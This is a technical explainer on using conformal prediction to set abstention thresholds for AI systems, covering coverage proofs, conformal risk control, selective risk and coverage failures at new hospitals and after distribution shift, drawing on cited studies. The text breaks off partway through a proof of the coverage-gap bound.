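# Setting abstention thresholds when deployment data differ from calibration data

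## How conformal calibration sets a threshold

An abstention threshold is the cutoff at which an AI system stops answering and passes a case to a person. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing this cutoff from labelled examples so that the error rate stays below a level the user fixes in advance. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s. The bound holds for any predictive model, accurate or not, and for any sample size. However, it requires the labelled calibration cases and the deployment cases to behave as if someone had shuffled them together. A new site (a deployment setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital, a camera location or a robot's workspace) can break that assumption on the first day.

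In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained a classifier to detect tumours in microscope images, using slides from three of the five clinics in the CAMELYON17 collection. The classifier correctly labelled 97.6 per cent of small tissue patches from those three clinics. They chose its threshold with 1,000 labelled patches, then ran it on images from the other two clinics.

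For each patch, the system returns a set of labels, and the threshold determines which labels are included. If the set contains only "tumour" or only "normal", the system can give that label as its answer. A set with both labels gives a pathologist no information, so the natural policy is to abstain and have the pathologist read the patch. Raising the threshold includes more labels, so the system makes fewer mistakes but sends more patches to the pathologist. On test patches like those used for calibration, the set contained the true label as often as the method guarantees, but at the two new clinics it did not.

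### The recipe

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, keeps the data for training the model apart from the data for choosing the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it for a classifier that outputs a probability for every label:

1. Fix the trained model and hold out n labelled cases that it never saw in training.
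2. Give each of these cases a nonconformity score, a number for how badly its true label fits the input according to the model. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th as the score threshold q. Here α is the target error level, the error rate the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
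4. For a new case, score every candidate label and include each one whose score is at most q.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, step 3 gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score and at most nine calibration cases score higher. Suppose q is 0.8. A label then enters the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.2. A patch with probabilities 0.97 for tumour and 0.03 for normal tissue gets the single label "tumour". A patch with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35 gets both labels, so the system abstains.

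A very accurate model can also produce an empty set. If q were 0.05, a label would need a probability of at least 0.95, and the patch with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 would get no label. An abstaining system has to treat the empty set as another reason to abstain.

Lowering α increases abstentions, as a study of prostate biopsies illustrates. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied the method to the grading of 354 cancer biopsies on a five-step scale. The biopsies came from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data. At α = 0.33, the true grade was missing from 108 sets (30.5 per cent), including ten empty ones, and 72 sets held more than one grade. At α = 0.2, the true grade was missing from 69 sets (19.5 per cent), but 153 sets held more than one grade.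 Both error rates were just below their targets, but the lower α more than doubled the number of biopsies for which the system could not narrow the result to one grade.

### Why the true label gets in often enough

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. Split conformal prediction gives coverage of at least 1 − α, and the proof is little more than a counting argument.

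Conformal calibration also needs exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random cases as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Random draws without replacement from a fixed pool are also exchangeable, although they are not independent, because each draw changes what remains. For example, if a hospital randomly shuffles its archive of biopsies, calibrates on the first 99 and treats the hundredth as new, the hundred cases are exchangeable.

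Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new case with its true label, which the system does not have. Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and assume for now that k ≤ n and that no two scores are equal.

1. The set contains the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q, where q is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores.
2. That happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. If fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, its rank is k or better, and otherwise its rank is worse than k.
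3. Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n + 1. *This line uses exchangeability.*
4. The probability of a rank of k or better is therefore k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α.

For n = 99 and α = 0.1, the coverage is exactly 90/100. In general, rounding up adds less than 1/(n+1) to the coverage. Ties can only raise it, so the lower bound holds even when scores are not distinct.

The four lines require no assumption about the model's quality. A poor model gives true labels high scores, so q rises and the sets grow until they contain the true label often enough. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case where the scores are random noise. Coverage still holds, but the sets are useless, random collections of labels.

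Line 3 depends on how the analyst uses the calibration data. A model tends to overfit its training cases, so reusing them for calibration would give artificially low scores, and a new case would land in the upper ranks too often. Picking the better of two models by their error on the calibration set also voids the guarantee, because the calibration cases have then influenced the score function and the new case has not. Line 3 can also fail at a new hospital. If an unfamiliar scanner makes the true labels score higher, the new case is no longer equally likely to take each rank, so the calculation in line 4 no longer applies.

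### The smallest usable calibration set

The proof assumed that k is at most n. When n is too small, the position k in step 3 of the recipe is past the end of the list of scores. With eight cases and α = 0.1, the position is ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, and there is no ninth score. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues set q to infinity by convention. Every label then enters every set, coverage is 100 per cent, and the system must abstain on every case.

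The threshold is infinite when (n+1)(1−α) > n, which rearranges to n < 1/α − 1. A finite threshold therefore needs at least 9 calibration cases at α = 0.1, 19 at α = 0.05, 99 at α = 0.01 and 999 at α = 0.001. With exactly nine cases at α = 0.1, q is the largest score.

Even a dataset that seems large can fall short of these minimums. For the simpler task of telling cancer from benign tissue, Olsson and colleagues used a confidence level of 99.9 per cent (α = 0.001) and a calibration set of 837 biopsies. On 794 test biopsies, they report one error, 618 correct single labels and 175 sets with both labels, which would go to a human reader. Under the recipe above, 837 cases are too few for a finite cutoff at that level, so all 794 sets would have contained both labels. They must therefore have used some variant of the calculation, and the textbook proof does not automatically apply to it.

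The minimum also applies to each threshold separately. At α = 0.1, a hospital that wants a cutoff for each diagnosis needs at least nine labelled cases of each one, and Mehrtens and colleagues say such data run short for rare conditions.

### Conformal risk control

Coverage measures one kind of error, a prediction set that omits the true label. Many abstaining systems produce a best guess with a confidence score instead of a set, and the designer has to decide how much confidence is enough. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal calibration to this setting and many others.

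Their rule works with a loss, a number that records how bad the outcome of a case is at a given setting λ. The loss must never exceed some bound B, and it must never rise as λ rises. Given n calibration cases, choose the smallest λ for which

(total calibration loss at λ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next case is at most α. (The theorem also has two technical conditions: the loss must be right-continuous in λ, and its value at the largest λ must not exceed α.)

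Suppose a system answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold λ and abstains otherwise. The loss is 1 when it answers incorrectly and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains, so B = 1. Raising λ can only remove answers, so it never increases the loss. The expected loss is the joint error, the share of all inputs that the system answers incorrectly.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the condition becomes (wrong answers + 1)/100 ≤ 0.1, which allows at most nine wrong answers on the calibration cases. Suppose the model's best guess is wrong on 20 of the 99. The system must then abstain on at least eleven of those, and the smallest threshold λ that achieves this is the confidence of the tenth most confident wrong guess (if no two confidences are equal). The system also abstains on every correct guess at or below that confidence. If the model's best guess is wrong on nine cases or fewer, the condition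 holds without any abstentions.

The extra B in the numerator is an upper bound on the new case's loss, which is unknown. If that loss were known, we could find λ*, the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Because the true loss cannot exceed B, any λ that satisfies the rule also meets this condition, so the chosen λ is at least λ*. Loss never rises with λ, so the new case's loss at the chosen λ is no greater than at λ*. The value of λ* does not depend on the order of the n + 1 cases, so under exchangeability the new case is equally likely to be any one of them. Its expected loss at λ* therefore equals the average, which is at most α.

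Split conformal prediction is a special case of this rule. If the loss is 1 when the true label's score exceeds q, the rule permits nine such cases out of 99 calibration cases, so q is again the 90th smallest score. The minimum calibration size is also the same. With eight cases, even total abstention gives (0 + 1)/9 ≈ 0.11, which is above 0.1, so no λ qualifies and the rule uses the largest λ available, at which the system answers nothing.

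The guarantee depends on the loss never rising with λ. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the loss can rise as well as fall, the rule can produce an expected loss arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the user chose. Selective risk, the share of answered inputs on which the system is wrong, can go up as λ rises, so this rule does not bound it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two steps. First, a loss that never rises with λ makes the choice of threshold stable, meaning that choosing it from n cases gives no higher expected loss than choosing it from all n + 1. Second, this stability yields the bound on risk. Other losses can still get a guarantee if stability can be proved for them another way.

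### One calibration sample or the average over many

Both guarantees are marginal, which means they average over the random draws of both the next case and the calibration sample. But a hospital draws one calibration sample, computes one threshold and uses it for months. The coverage of that threshold may be above or below 1 − α.

If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, the coverage of the deployed threshold varies between calibration sets exactly according to a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is about 0.03, so a coverage of 0.85 would not be unusual. Angelopoulos and Bates give a typical range of 0.88 to 0.92 for 1,000 calibration cases.

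Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, concludes that for large samples and continuous scores, the deployed set covers less than the target for about half of all calibration samples. With 99 calibration cases, the share is about 46 per cent. The polyp-segmentation experiment in the risk-control paper has a similar spread. Over 1,000 random splits of pooled images, with 1,000 calibration images per split and a target of 0.1, the system missed an average share of 0.0987 of polyp pixels, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The average is within the target, but many individual splits must have exceeded it. Part of the spread comes from testing on only 781 images.

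A training-conditional guarantee addresses this by bounding the error of the deployed threshold for most calibration samples, say 90 per cent of them. To obtain one, the user aims for an error rate below α. Under a general inequality that Pournaderi cites, the chance that the error exceeds its nominal level by more than γ is at most e^(−2nγ²). For 1,000 cases and a 10 per cent chance of failure, γ is about 0.034, so a user who wants an error rate of 0.1 should run the procedure at 0.066. For 99 cases the same inequality gives γ ≈ 0.108, which exceeds the target error rate of 0.1 and would force an infinite threshold. The exact Beta calculation requires a much smaller correction. Taking the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th cuts the chance of under-coverage to about 6 per cent.

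The minimum calibration size also rises. With n cases, the most cautious finite threshold is the largest score, and its coverage falls below 0.9 with probability 0.9ⁿ. Keeping that probability below 10 per cent requires at least 22 cases, compared with nine for the marginal guarantee.

The stronger guarantee requires more than exchangeability, because the quantiles of an exchangeable sample may not settle near fixed values as the sample grows. The positive results in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore assume independent draws from a single distribution.

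Neither guarantee holds for each kind of patient separately. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90 per cent of people belong to group A and 10 per cent to group B. If the sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B, overall coverage is still the promised 90 per cent. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a more ordinary version of the problem in hospital records, where the same threshold applies to patients with and without a given measurement even when the model's errors differ between them.

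## Which errors the threshold bounds, and when it has become useless

The coverage guarantee applies to prediction sets. Its implications for the answers depend on an extra rule for acting on a set, which is to answer if the set contains exactly one label and abstain otherwise.

### From a set to an answer

With two labels, and one minus the model's probability as the nonconformity score, the rule is a confidence threshold. At q = 0.8, the set excludes the less likely label only if its probability is below 0.2, so the system answers exactly when its confidence in the best guess exceeds 0.8. At q = 0.3, a label needs a probability of at least 0.7, and the set is empty if neither label reaches it. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 therefore reduces abstention by turning empty sets into single labels, but raising it further increases abstention.

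With more labels, the two policies can disagree, because the set rule depends on the probabilities of the rival labels, which a direct confidence threshold ignores. If q is still 0.8 and a model gives one diagnosis a probability of 0.30 and seventy others 0.01 each, only the first reaches 0.2, so the system answers with 30 per cent confidence. If the model instead gives two diagnoses 0.75 and 0.25, both enter the set and the system abstains. A direct threshold of 0.5 would reverse both decisions.

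### Joint error and selective risk

When the system gives a wrong label, the set has omitted the true one. So if at most a share α of sets omit the true label, the system answers at most a share α of all inputs wrongly. A coverage guarantee therefore also bounds this joint error. The joint error can be well below α, because the system abstains when the set is empty or contains two wrong labels, but both cases still count against coverage. A user who cares only about wrong answers can apply conformal risk control directly to the joint error and may need fewer abstentions.

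Selective risk counts the same wrong answers, but as a share of the answers given:

selective risk = joint error / answer rate.

A system that answers 5 per cent of inputs and gets 80 per cent of those answers wrong has a joint error of 4 per cent, so it meets a joint-error target of 5 per cent. A hospital can use the joint error to estimate how many wrong answers to expect per thousand patients, but a doctor looking at one answer needs the selective risk, which is the share of given answers that are wrong, here 80 per cent.

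Coverage can be high even when many single-label answers are wrong. Suppose there are two labels and 80 per cent of the prediction sets contain both, so those sets always include the true label. If half of the remaining single-label answers are wrong, coverage is still 90 per cent.

A system that never answers has zero joint error, so it meets every joint-error bound at every site. Its selective risk would be zero divided by zero, which Lee, Jung and Park (2025) set equal to α by convention in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*. Under that convention, the system also passes the selective-risk test.

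*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal risk control to a language model that can reply "I don't know". Its confidence scores include how often further sampled responses agree with the first one. The guarantee bounds the joint error, counting an answer as wrong if it does not match the reference. Always abstaining would also meet this bound, so the method uses the smallest threshold that meets it. Lee and colleagues describe the joint error as an un-normalised surrogate for selective risk, which their own method controls directly as questions arrive one at a time.

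Later work has not always distinguished the error rate among accepted inputs from the average over all inputs. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) let a model refuse programming tasks it is unlikely to solve. The loss for an accepted task is the probability that k generated programs are all incorrect, and the loss for a refused task is zero. They describe the result as a bound on the risk of failure once the system has accepted a task. However, the bounded average includes the refused tasks at zero, so refusing more tasks lowers it even if the model does no better on the tasks it accepts.

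### Why a higher threshold can make the answers worse

Raising λ can increase selective risk because it removes correct answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets two wrong, its second most confident answer and its least confident. Its selective risk is 20 per cent. If λ rises until only the four most confident answers remain, one of the four is wrong and the selective risk is 25 per cent. With two answers left, it is 50 per cent. Over the same steps, the joint error falls from two in ten to one in ten.

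*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* puts selective risk into the form that conformal risk control needs by assigning a loss of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer and α to an abstention. If the system answers at all, its average loss is at most α exactly when its selective risk is at most α. Raising the threshold λ past an answer's confidence turns that answer into an abstention, which lowers the loss from 1 to α if the answer was wrong but raises it from 0 to α if it was correct. The proof of conformal risk control requires that the loss never increase as λ rises, so it does not cover this loss.

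The rule can then pick a threshold that looks safe by luck. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, work through an example with m unsafe settings and one safe setting at the end of the list. At each unsafe setting, the loss is 1 with probability p, independently of the others. The rule stops at the first setting whose calibration losses look low enough. If each unsafe setting passes with probability r, the expected loss is

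p × (1 − (1 − r)^m).

With n = 99, α = 0.1 and p = 0.2, an unsafe setting passes if it has at most nine losses, where about twenty are typical. This happens with probability 0.0027. With 100 unsafe settings, the expected loss is 0.047, which is within the target, but with 1,000, it is 0.186, almost twice the target. Real thresholds are less erratic because neighbouring settings answer nearly the same inputs, but the example shows that the guarantee now depends on how many settings the rule searches.

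### Ways to bound selective risk

The standard alternative is Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed in 2021. It replaces the search for the first acceptable threshold with a set of hypothesis tests:

1. Fix a finite list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each candidate, take as the null hypothesis that its risk exceeds α, and compute a p-value from the calibration cases.
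3. Correct for multiple testing, so that the chance of accepting even one unsafe threshold is at most δ.
4. Among the accepted thresholds, use the one that answers the most inputs. If the tests accept none, abstain on everything.

If the calibration and deployment data are drawn independently from the same distribution, the deployed threshold then has a risk of at most α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of possible calibration sets. The loss doesn't have to be monotonic in λ, because each threshold is tested separately.

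Certifying a threshold takes more labelled calibration cases when the system answers a smaller share of inputs. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and ten candidate thresholds, the simplest correction gives each test a tenth of δ, or 0.01. If a threshold's selective risk were above 0.1, the chance of k correct answers in a row would be below 0.9^k, which first drops under 0.01 at k = 44. Even a candidate with no errors therefore needs 44 answered calibration cases. If the system answers one input in ten at that threshold, this takes about 440 labelled cases.

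Aldirawi and colleagues instead keep the original rule and bound how far the expected loss can exceed α. For m settings and n independent calibration cases, the excess is at most of order √(log m / n), and they construct distributions for which it reaches that order. With 100 settings and 1,000 cases, the bound on the excess is 0.056, so a user with a target of 0.1 can calibrate at 0.044 to compensate.

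This correction works only if the final setting's true average loss is already at or below the reduced target. Total abstention meets this condition for the joint error, because its loss is zero. For the selective loss above, total abstention has a loss of exactly α, which exceeds the reduced target. At α = 0.1, the final setting would have to answer at least 56 per cent of inputs, even if all its answers were correct. The correction is therefore least useful for weak models, which need to abstain most often.

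A third approach measures how much the chosen threshold depends on any single case. With the cases sorted by confidence, K is the largest number of places the threshold moves when one case is removed. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* proves that selective risk exceeds α by at most 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1). K is small if the error rate among answers crosses α once and then stays away from it. K can be large if the error rate stays just above α over a long range of thresholds, because removing one case can then move the threshold a long way.

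The paper tests this with 1,000 calibration images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and a target accuracy of 90 per cent among answers. The estimated excess was only 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90 per cent with uncorrected conformal risk control and slightly above it with the corrected version. Learn then Test abstained the most, as expected from its stricter guarantee, and its results varied more. However, the estimate of 0.006 comes from resampling the calibration data, and nobody has yet proved that it is reliable, so the corrected version has weaker support than it would appear from the theorem alone.

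A valid selective-risk guarantee can still require abstaining on a large share of cases. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) had to abstain on 51 per cent of cases to certify a detector of unfaithful reasoning in language models.

### What an uninformative score costs

All these methods need a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model errs on 40 per cent of inputs and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. Any threshold λ then selects, in effect, a random sample of inputs, and 40 per cent of the answers are wrong. If the system answers a share a of inputs, its joint error is 0.4a, so under a joint-error target of 5 per cent it can answer at most 12.5 per cent of inputs. Under a selective-risk target of 5 per cent, it cannot answer any.

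With a perfect score, every correct guess would have a higher confidence than every wrong one. The same model could then answer 65 per cent of inputs under the joint-error target, made up of the 60 per cent it gets right and 5 per cent it gets wrong. Under the selective-risk target it could answer about 63 per cent. The model's accuracy has not changed, so the difference from the earlier score comes entirely from how well the new one ranks the guesses.

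The joint-error guarantee cannot reveal this difference, since it holds whether the system answers 12.5 per cent of inputs or 65. Four other measures can:

- The abstention rate is the share of inputs that the system passes to a person.
- The frequency of infinite thresholds is the share of calibration samples, or of sites, for which the system ends up answering nothing.
- The error among answers is the selective risk on test data. It means little without the number of answers behind it.
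- The gain over random abstention is the model's error rate on all inputs minus its error rate among answers. Abstaining at random leaves the error among answers unchanged in expectation, so its gain is zero.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report enough to calculate most of these for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They calibrated Google's Gemini Pro on 800 questions and tested it on 200. In the configuration with the fewest abstentions (2.4 per cent), the joint error was 0.195, so the model gets about 20 per cent of the questions wrong. They compared three confidence scores. The match count is how many of ten further responses agree with the first. The expected match count is the model's own estimate of that number, which need not be a whole number. The log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to its response. The last two columns below come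 from dividing their average joint errors by their average answer rates.

| Confidence score | α | Abstention rate | Joint error | Error among answers | Gain over random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected match count | 0.2 | 11.5% | 0.142 | 16% | 4 points |
| Expected match count | 0.1 | 65.3% | 0.071 | 20% | about 0 |
| Log-probability | 0.2 | 37.1% | 0.143 | 23% | −3 points |
| Log-probability | 0.1 | 54.4% | 0.062 | 14% | 6 points |
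| Match count | 0.2 | 14.0% | 0.134 | 16% | 4 points |
| Match count | 0.1 | 100% | 0 | no answers | none |

Every joint error is within its target. But when the target for the expected match count dropped from 0.2 to 0.1, the system abstained on more than half of the questions it had been answering, and its remaining answers were no more accurate. At 65 per cent abstention, it did about as well as a system that abstains at random. Each row has only 70 to 180 answers, so the error among answers is uncertain by three to five points, which is too uncertain to rank the scores from this table. The table does show that a system can halve its joint error mainly by answering fewer questions.

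The match count failed at α = 0.1, and more calibration data made it worse. With 60 calibration questions, the abstention rate averaged 92 per cent. The reported spread is consistent with nine calibration samples that led to total abstention and one that led the system to answer about 81 per cent of questions. From 300 questions upwards, every sample led to total abstention. The likely reason is that the score takes only whole values, which produces many ties. All ten responses agreed with the first on about 81 per cent of questions, and the wrong answers in that group made up about 12 per cent of all questions. No threshold can separate tied scores, so the system could keep wrong answers below 10 per cent of all questions only by answering nothing.

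### Three causes of high abstention

An abstention rate of 90 per cent can come from a weak score, too few calibration cases or an allowance for differences between sites. Each cause has a different remedy, so it helps to know which one is responsible.

More calibration data helps only when the problem is too little data. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested the model on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. At α = 0.05, the system abstained on everything with 10 or 15 calibration cases, as it must with fewer than 19. With the expected match count, abstention was 36 per cent at 20 cases, 61 per cent at 30 and 42 per cent at 40. These averages over ten samples are noisy at such small sizes, but the rule itself produces this kind of rise and fall. Between 19 and 38 cases, it permits no wrong answers on the calibration data, so an added case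 can raise the threshold but not lower it. At 39 cases, it permits one wrong answer, so the threshold can fall. By 900 cases, abstention had settled near 32 per cent.

With the log-probability score, abstention on the same puzzles was still 61 per cent at 3,200 cases. More labels would not remove this abstention because it comes from the score. The puzzles often have long answers, and the probability of a long response depends heavily on its length.

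The amount of data needed also depends on the bound. At α = 0.1 with 900 cases, conformal risk control abstained on 12 per cent of the puzzles when it used the expected match count as its score. With the same score, a high-probability method based on the empirical Bernstein inequality, which applies to any loss between 0 and 1, abstained on 99 per cent, falling to 29 per cent with 3,200 cases. Another high-probability method, which used an inequality designed for losses that are either 0 or 1, abstained on only 12 per cent with 900 cases, so most of the difference came from the looseness of the empirical Bernstein inequality.

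An allowance for shift raises the threshold so that the bound still holds if the new site differs from the calibration data. To measure how much abstention it adds, one can calibrate twice on the same cases, with and without the allowance, and compare the abstention rates. The increase depends on the score. If the allowance lowers the working target from 0.05 to 0.01 for the model that errs on 40 per cent of inputs, the largest possible answer rate falls from 65 to 61 per cent with a perfect score and from 12.5 to 2.5 per cent with an uninformative one. In both cases the smallest usable calibration set grows from 19 cases to 99.

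## What goes wrong at a new site

A hospital that installs an abstaining system usually gets a fixed threshold chosen from cases collected elsewhere. The hospital's patients, equipment and clinical practice all affect the system's scores, and they may differ from those at the sites where the cases were collected.

### Three kinds of shift

Each case has an input, such as a scan or a patient record, and a true label. Two sites can differ in their inputs, in how common each label is, or in how the inputs relate to the labels.

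Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but any given input has the same chance of each label at both sites. Suppose a threshold covers the true diagnosis for 95 per cent of patients under 70 and for 80 per cent of older patients. Coverage is 90 per cent at a hospital where a third of the patients are older, but 83 per cent at one where four in five are older, even if nothing else differs.

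Under label shift, or prevalence shift, some labels become more or less common, but the cases with each label look the same as before. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* gives figures that show how much this could reduce coverage. One of its models predicts deaths in intensive care from first-day records. At a target of 90 per cent, overall coverage was 89.5 per cent, but the prediction sets included death for only 16.1 per cent of the patients who died. If 10 per cent of patients die, coverage among survivors must be about 98 per cent. In a unit where 20 per cent die, the same threshold would cover only about 81 per cent of patients. Calibrating by both outcome and predicted risk raised coverage of the deaths to 90.8 per cent, but the system returned both labels for 63.7 per cent of patients.

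The relation between inputs and labels can also change. Suppose one hospital keeps dying patients on its wards and another moves them to a hospice. Two patients with identical first-day records, one at each hospital, then have different chances of dying in hospital, and no one can detect the difference from the records alone.

Real sites often mix all three. A new scanner changes the images, and if the old scanner could never have produced a particular image, it is hard to say whether that image's chance of showing a tumour has stayed the same. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) argue in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples* that covariate shift is not well defined for complex image datasets.

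A model's scores can change even when the cases stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only the settings used to run eight language models, such as numerical precision and sampling randomness. Across four benchmarks and twelve configurations, they found that coverage measured with the same settings for calibration and testing can be substantially higher than the coverage a user gets with different settings.

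### A fixed threshold fails in both directions

Coverage depends only on how the scores of the true labels compare with q. Suppose these scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at the calibration hospital. With plenty of calibration data and α = 0.1, q is 1.28. The table shows what happens if the mean moves up or down by 1 at a new site.

| Site | Mean score of true labels | True labels missed at q = 1.28 | Threshold that would miss 10% |
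|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration hospital | 0 | 10% | 1.28 |
| Harder site | 1 | 39% | 2.28 |
| Easier site | −1 | 1% | 0.28 |

At the harder site, the system misses the true label almost four times as often as its guarantee allows. At the easier site it meets the guarantee, but it includes every wrong label that scores between 0.28 and 1.28. If a case has one such label alongside the true one, the system abstains when it could have answered correctly. Staff would notice the extra abstentions, but they would discover the missed labels only by checking outcomes.

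### How large the failures have been

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment. The shift was over time rather than between sites, but it creates the same problem for the threshold. Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on half of the records from February to July 2020, and tested them on later records. Each calibration set had at least 35,737 cases, so sampling noise in the threshold was negligible. The target was 90 per cent, and the figures below are averages over 50 training runs.

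| What the model predicts | Possible labels | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms, by item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Delivery terms, by order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
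| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The pandemic did not affect one task but severely degraded performance on three others. As a control, Lee repeated the procedure on pre-pandemic records from 2018 and 2019 and found losses 6 to 143 times smaller. The models for sales group and shipping condition relied mainly on the sales document number, and almost none of the document numbers in the test records had appeared in the training data.

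On the three worst tasks, the prediction sets shrank as coverage fell sharply. The models were assigning high confidence to wrong answers, so a system that abstains on large sets could have answered more often as its answers got worse. A low abstention rate at a new site is therefore not evidence that the threshold still works.

Tests for a change in the data did not help much in predicting the loss of coverage either. Lee ran three standard tests, and they detected a shift on all eight tasks, but their results had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss. The top feature's share of the model's feature importance was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across 16 tasks, including eight from outside the supply chain. However, this measure would have raised a false alarm for the sales-office task, and it was much less informative for neural networks.

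Averages over many hospitals can also hide failures. An earlier abstract of *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* reports that, on the GOSSIS collection of intensive-care records, standard calibration covered 90 per cent of patients overall but only 82 per cent of a subgroup with few missing measurements. This may be partly because doctors tend to order more tests for sicker patients. The full paper uses a revised design, with 106,488 records from 82 hospitals, and divides patients by whether one chosen measurement is missing. Coverage in the worse-calibrated group differed from the target by an average of 2.9 to 4.0 percentage points, depending on the model.

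Coverage can be correct for every subgroup when hospitals are pooled, yet wrong at each hospital. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* constructs an example with two hospitals and two equally common groups of patients. Coverage at one hospital is 80 per cent for the first group and 100 per cent for the second, and the other hospital has the reverse. Each group's pooled coverage is exactly 90 per cent, but its coverage at each hospital is 10 points above or below that. The effect is milder in the hospital records. For a logistic regression model, giving each group its own threshold reduced the worst group's error by 1.8 points when errors at different hospitals could cancel out, but by only 0.7 points when they could not.

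Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, found a similar pattern across image categories. They tested three families of vision-language models (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP), which classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each candidate label. They calibrated on half of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, then tested on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same 1,000 categories. Overall coverage was about 86 per cent for all three families, against a target of 90 per cent. But coverage was below 70 per cent in between 10 and 12 per cent of categories, when almost none would fall that low by chance, and it was zero in the worst category.

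Images that the models classified correctly kept average coverage high. The set contained the true label at least 97 per cent of the time when the best guess was correct, but only 65 to 75 per cent of the time when the guess was wrong. Categories with many wrong guesses therefore had low coverage, but Sharma and Dutta's measurements on the original photographs barely predicted which categories these would be (the correlations were between 0.06 and 0.19). Larger models were more accurate on the drawings, but about as many categories still had coverage below 70 per cent.

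Sharma and Dutta raised the coverage target for CLIP to 99.9 per cent, but the worst category still reached only 31 per cent coverage, and the average prediction set contained 453 of the 1,000 labels. Calibrating each category on labelled drawings raised the worst category's coverage to 75 per cent. With five or fewer labelled drawings per category, however, the thresholds were infinite, because a finite threshold at α = 0.1 requires at least nine cases.

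In the same study, a threshold calibrated on the drawings erred in the opposite direction, covering 93 per cent of ordinary photographs instead of the 90 per cent it was set for.

The loss of coverage depends on the model and the score as well as the site. In 2022, Yilmaz and Heckel reported results on ImageNet-Sketch for an image classifier calibrated to 90 per cent coverage on ImageNet. Adaptive prediction sets, which score a label by adding up the probabilities of the labels ranked above it, covered 64 per cent. Thresholding each label's probability gave smaller sets but covered only 38 per cent. A score that performs best at the calibration site can therefore lose the most coverage elsewhere.

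### The coverage-gap bound

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on how far coverage can fall. The limit depends on total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that don't overlap.

Let S be the list of n calibration scores followed by the new case's true-label score. Let Sⁱ be the same list with the new score and the i-th calibration score swapped. For split conformal prediction,

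coverage ≥ 1 − α − [d(S, S¹) + … + d(S, Sⁿ)] / (n + 1),

where d is the total variation distance. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them leaves the distribution unchanged, so every distance is zero and the original guarantee returns.

The proof adapts the earlier counting argument. As before, let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and assume that k ≤ n and that no two scores are equal.

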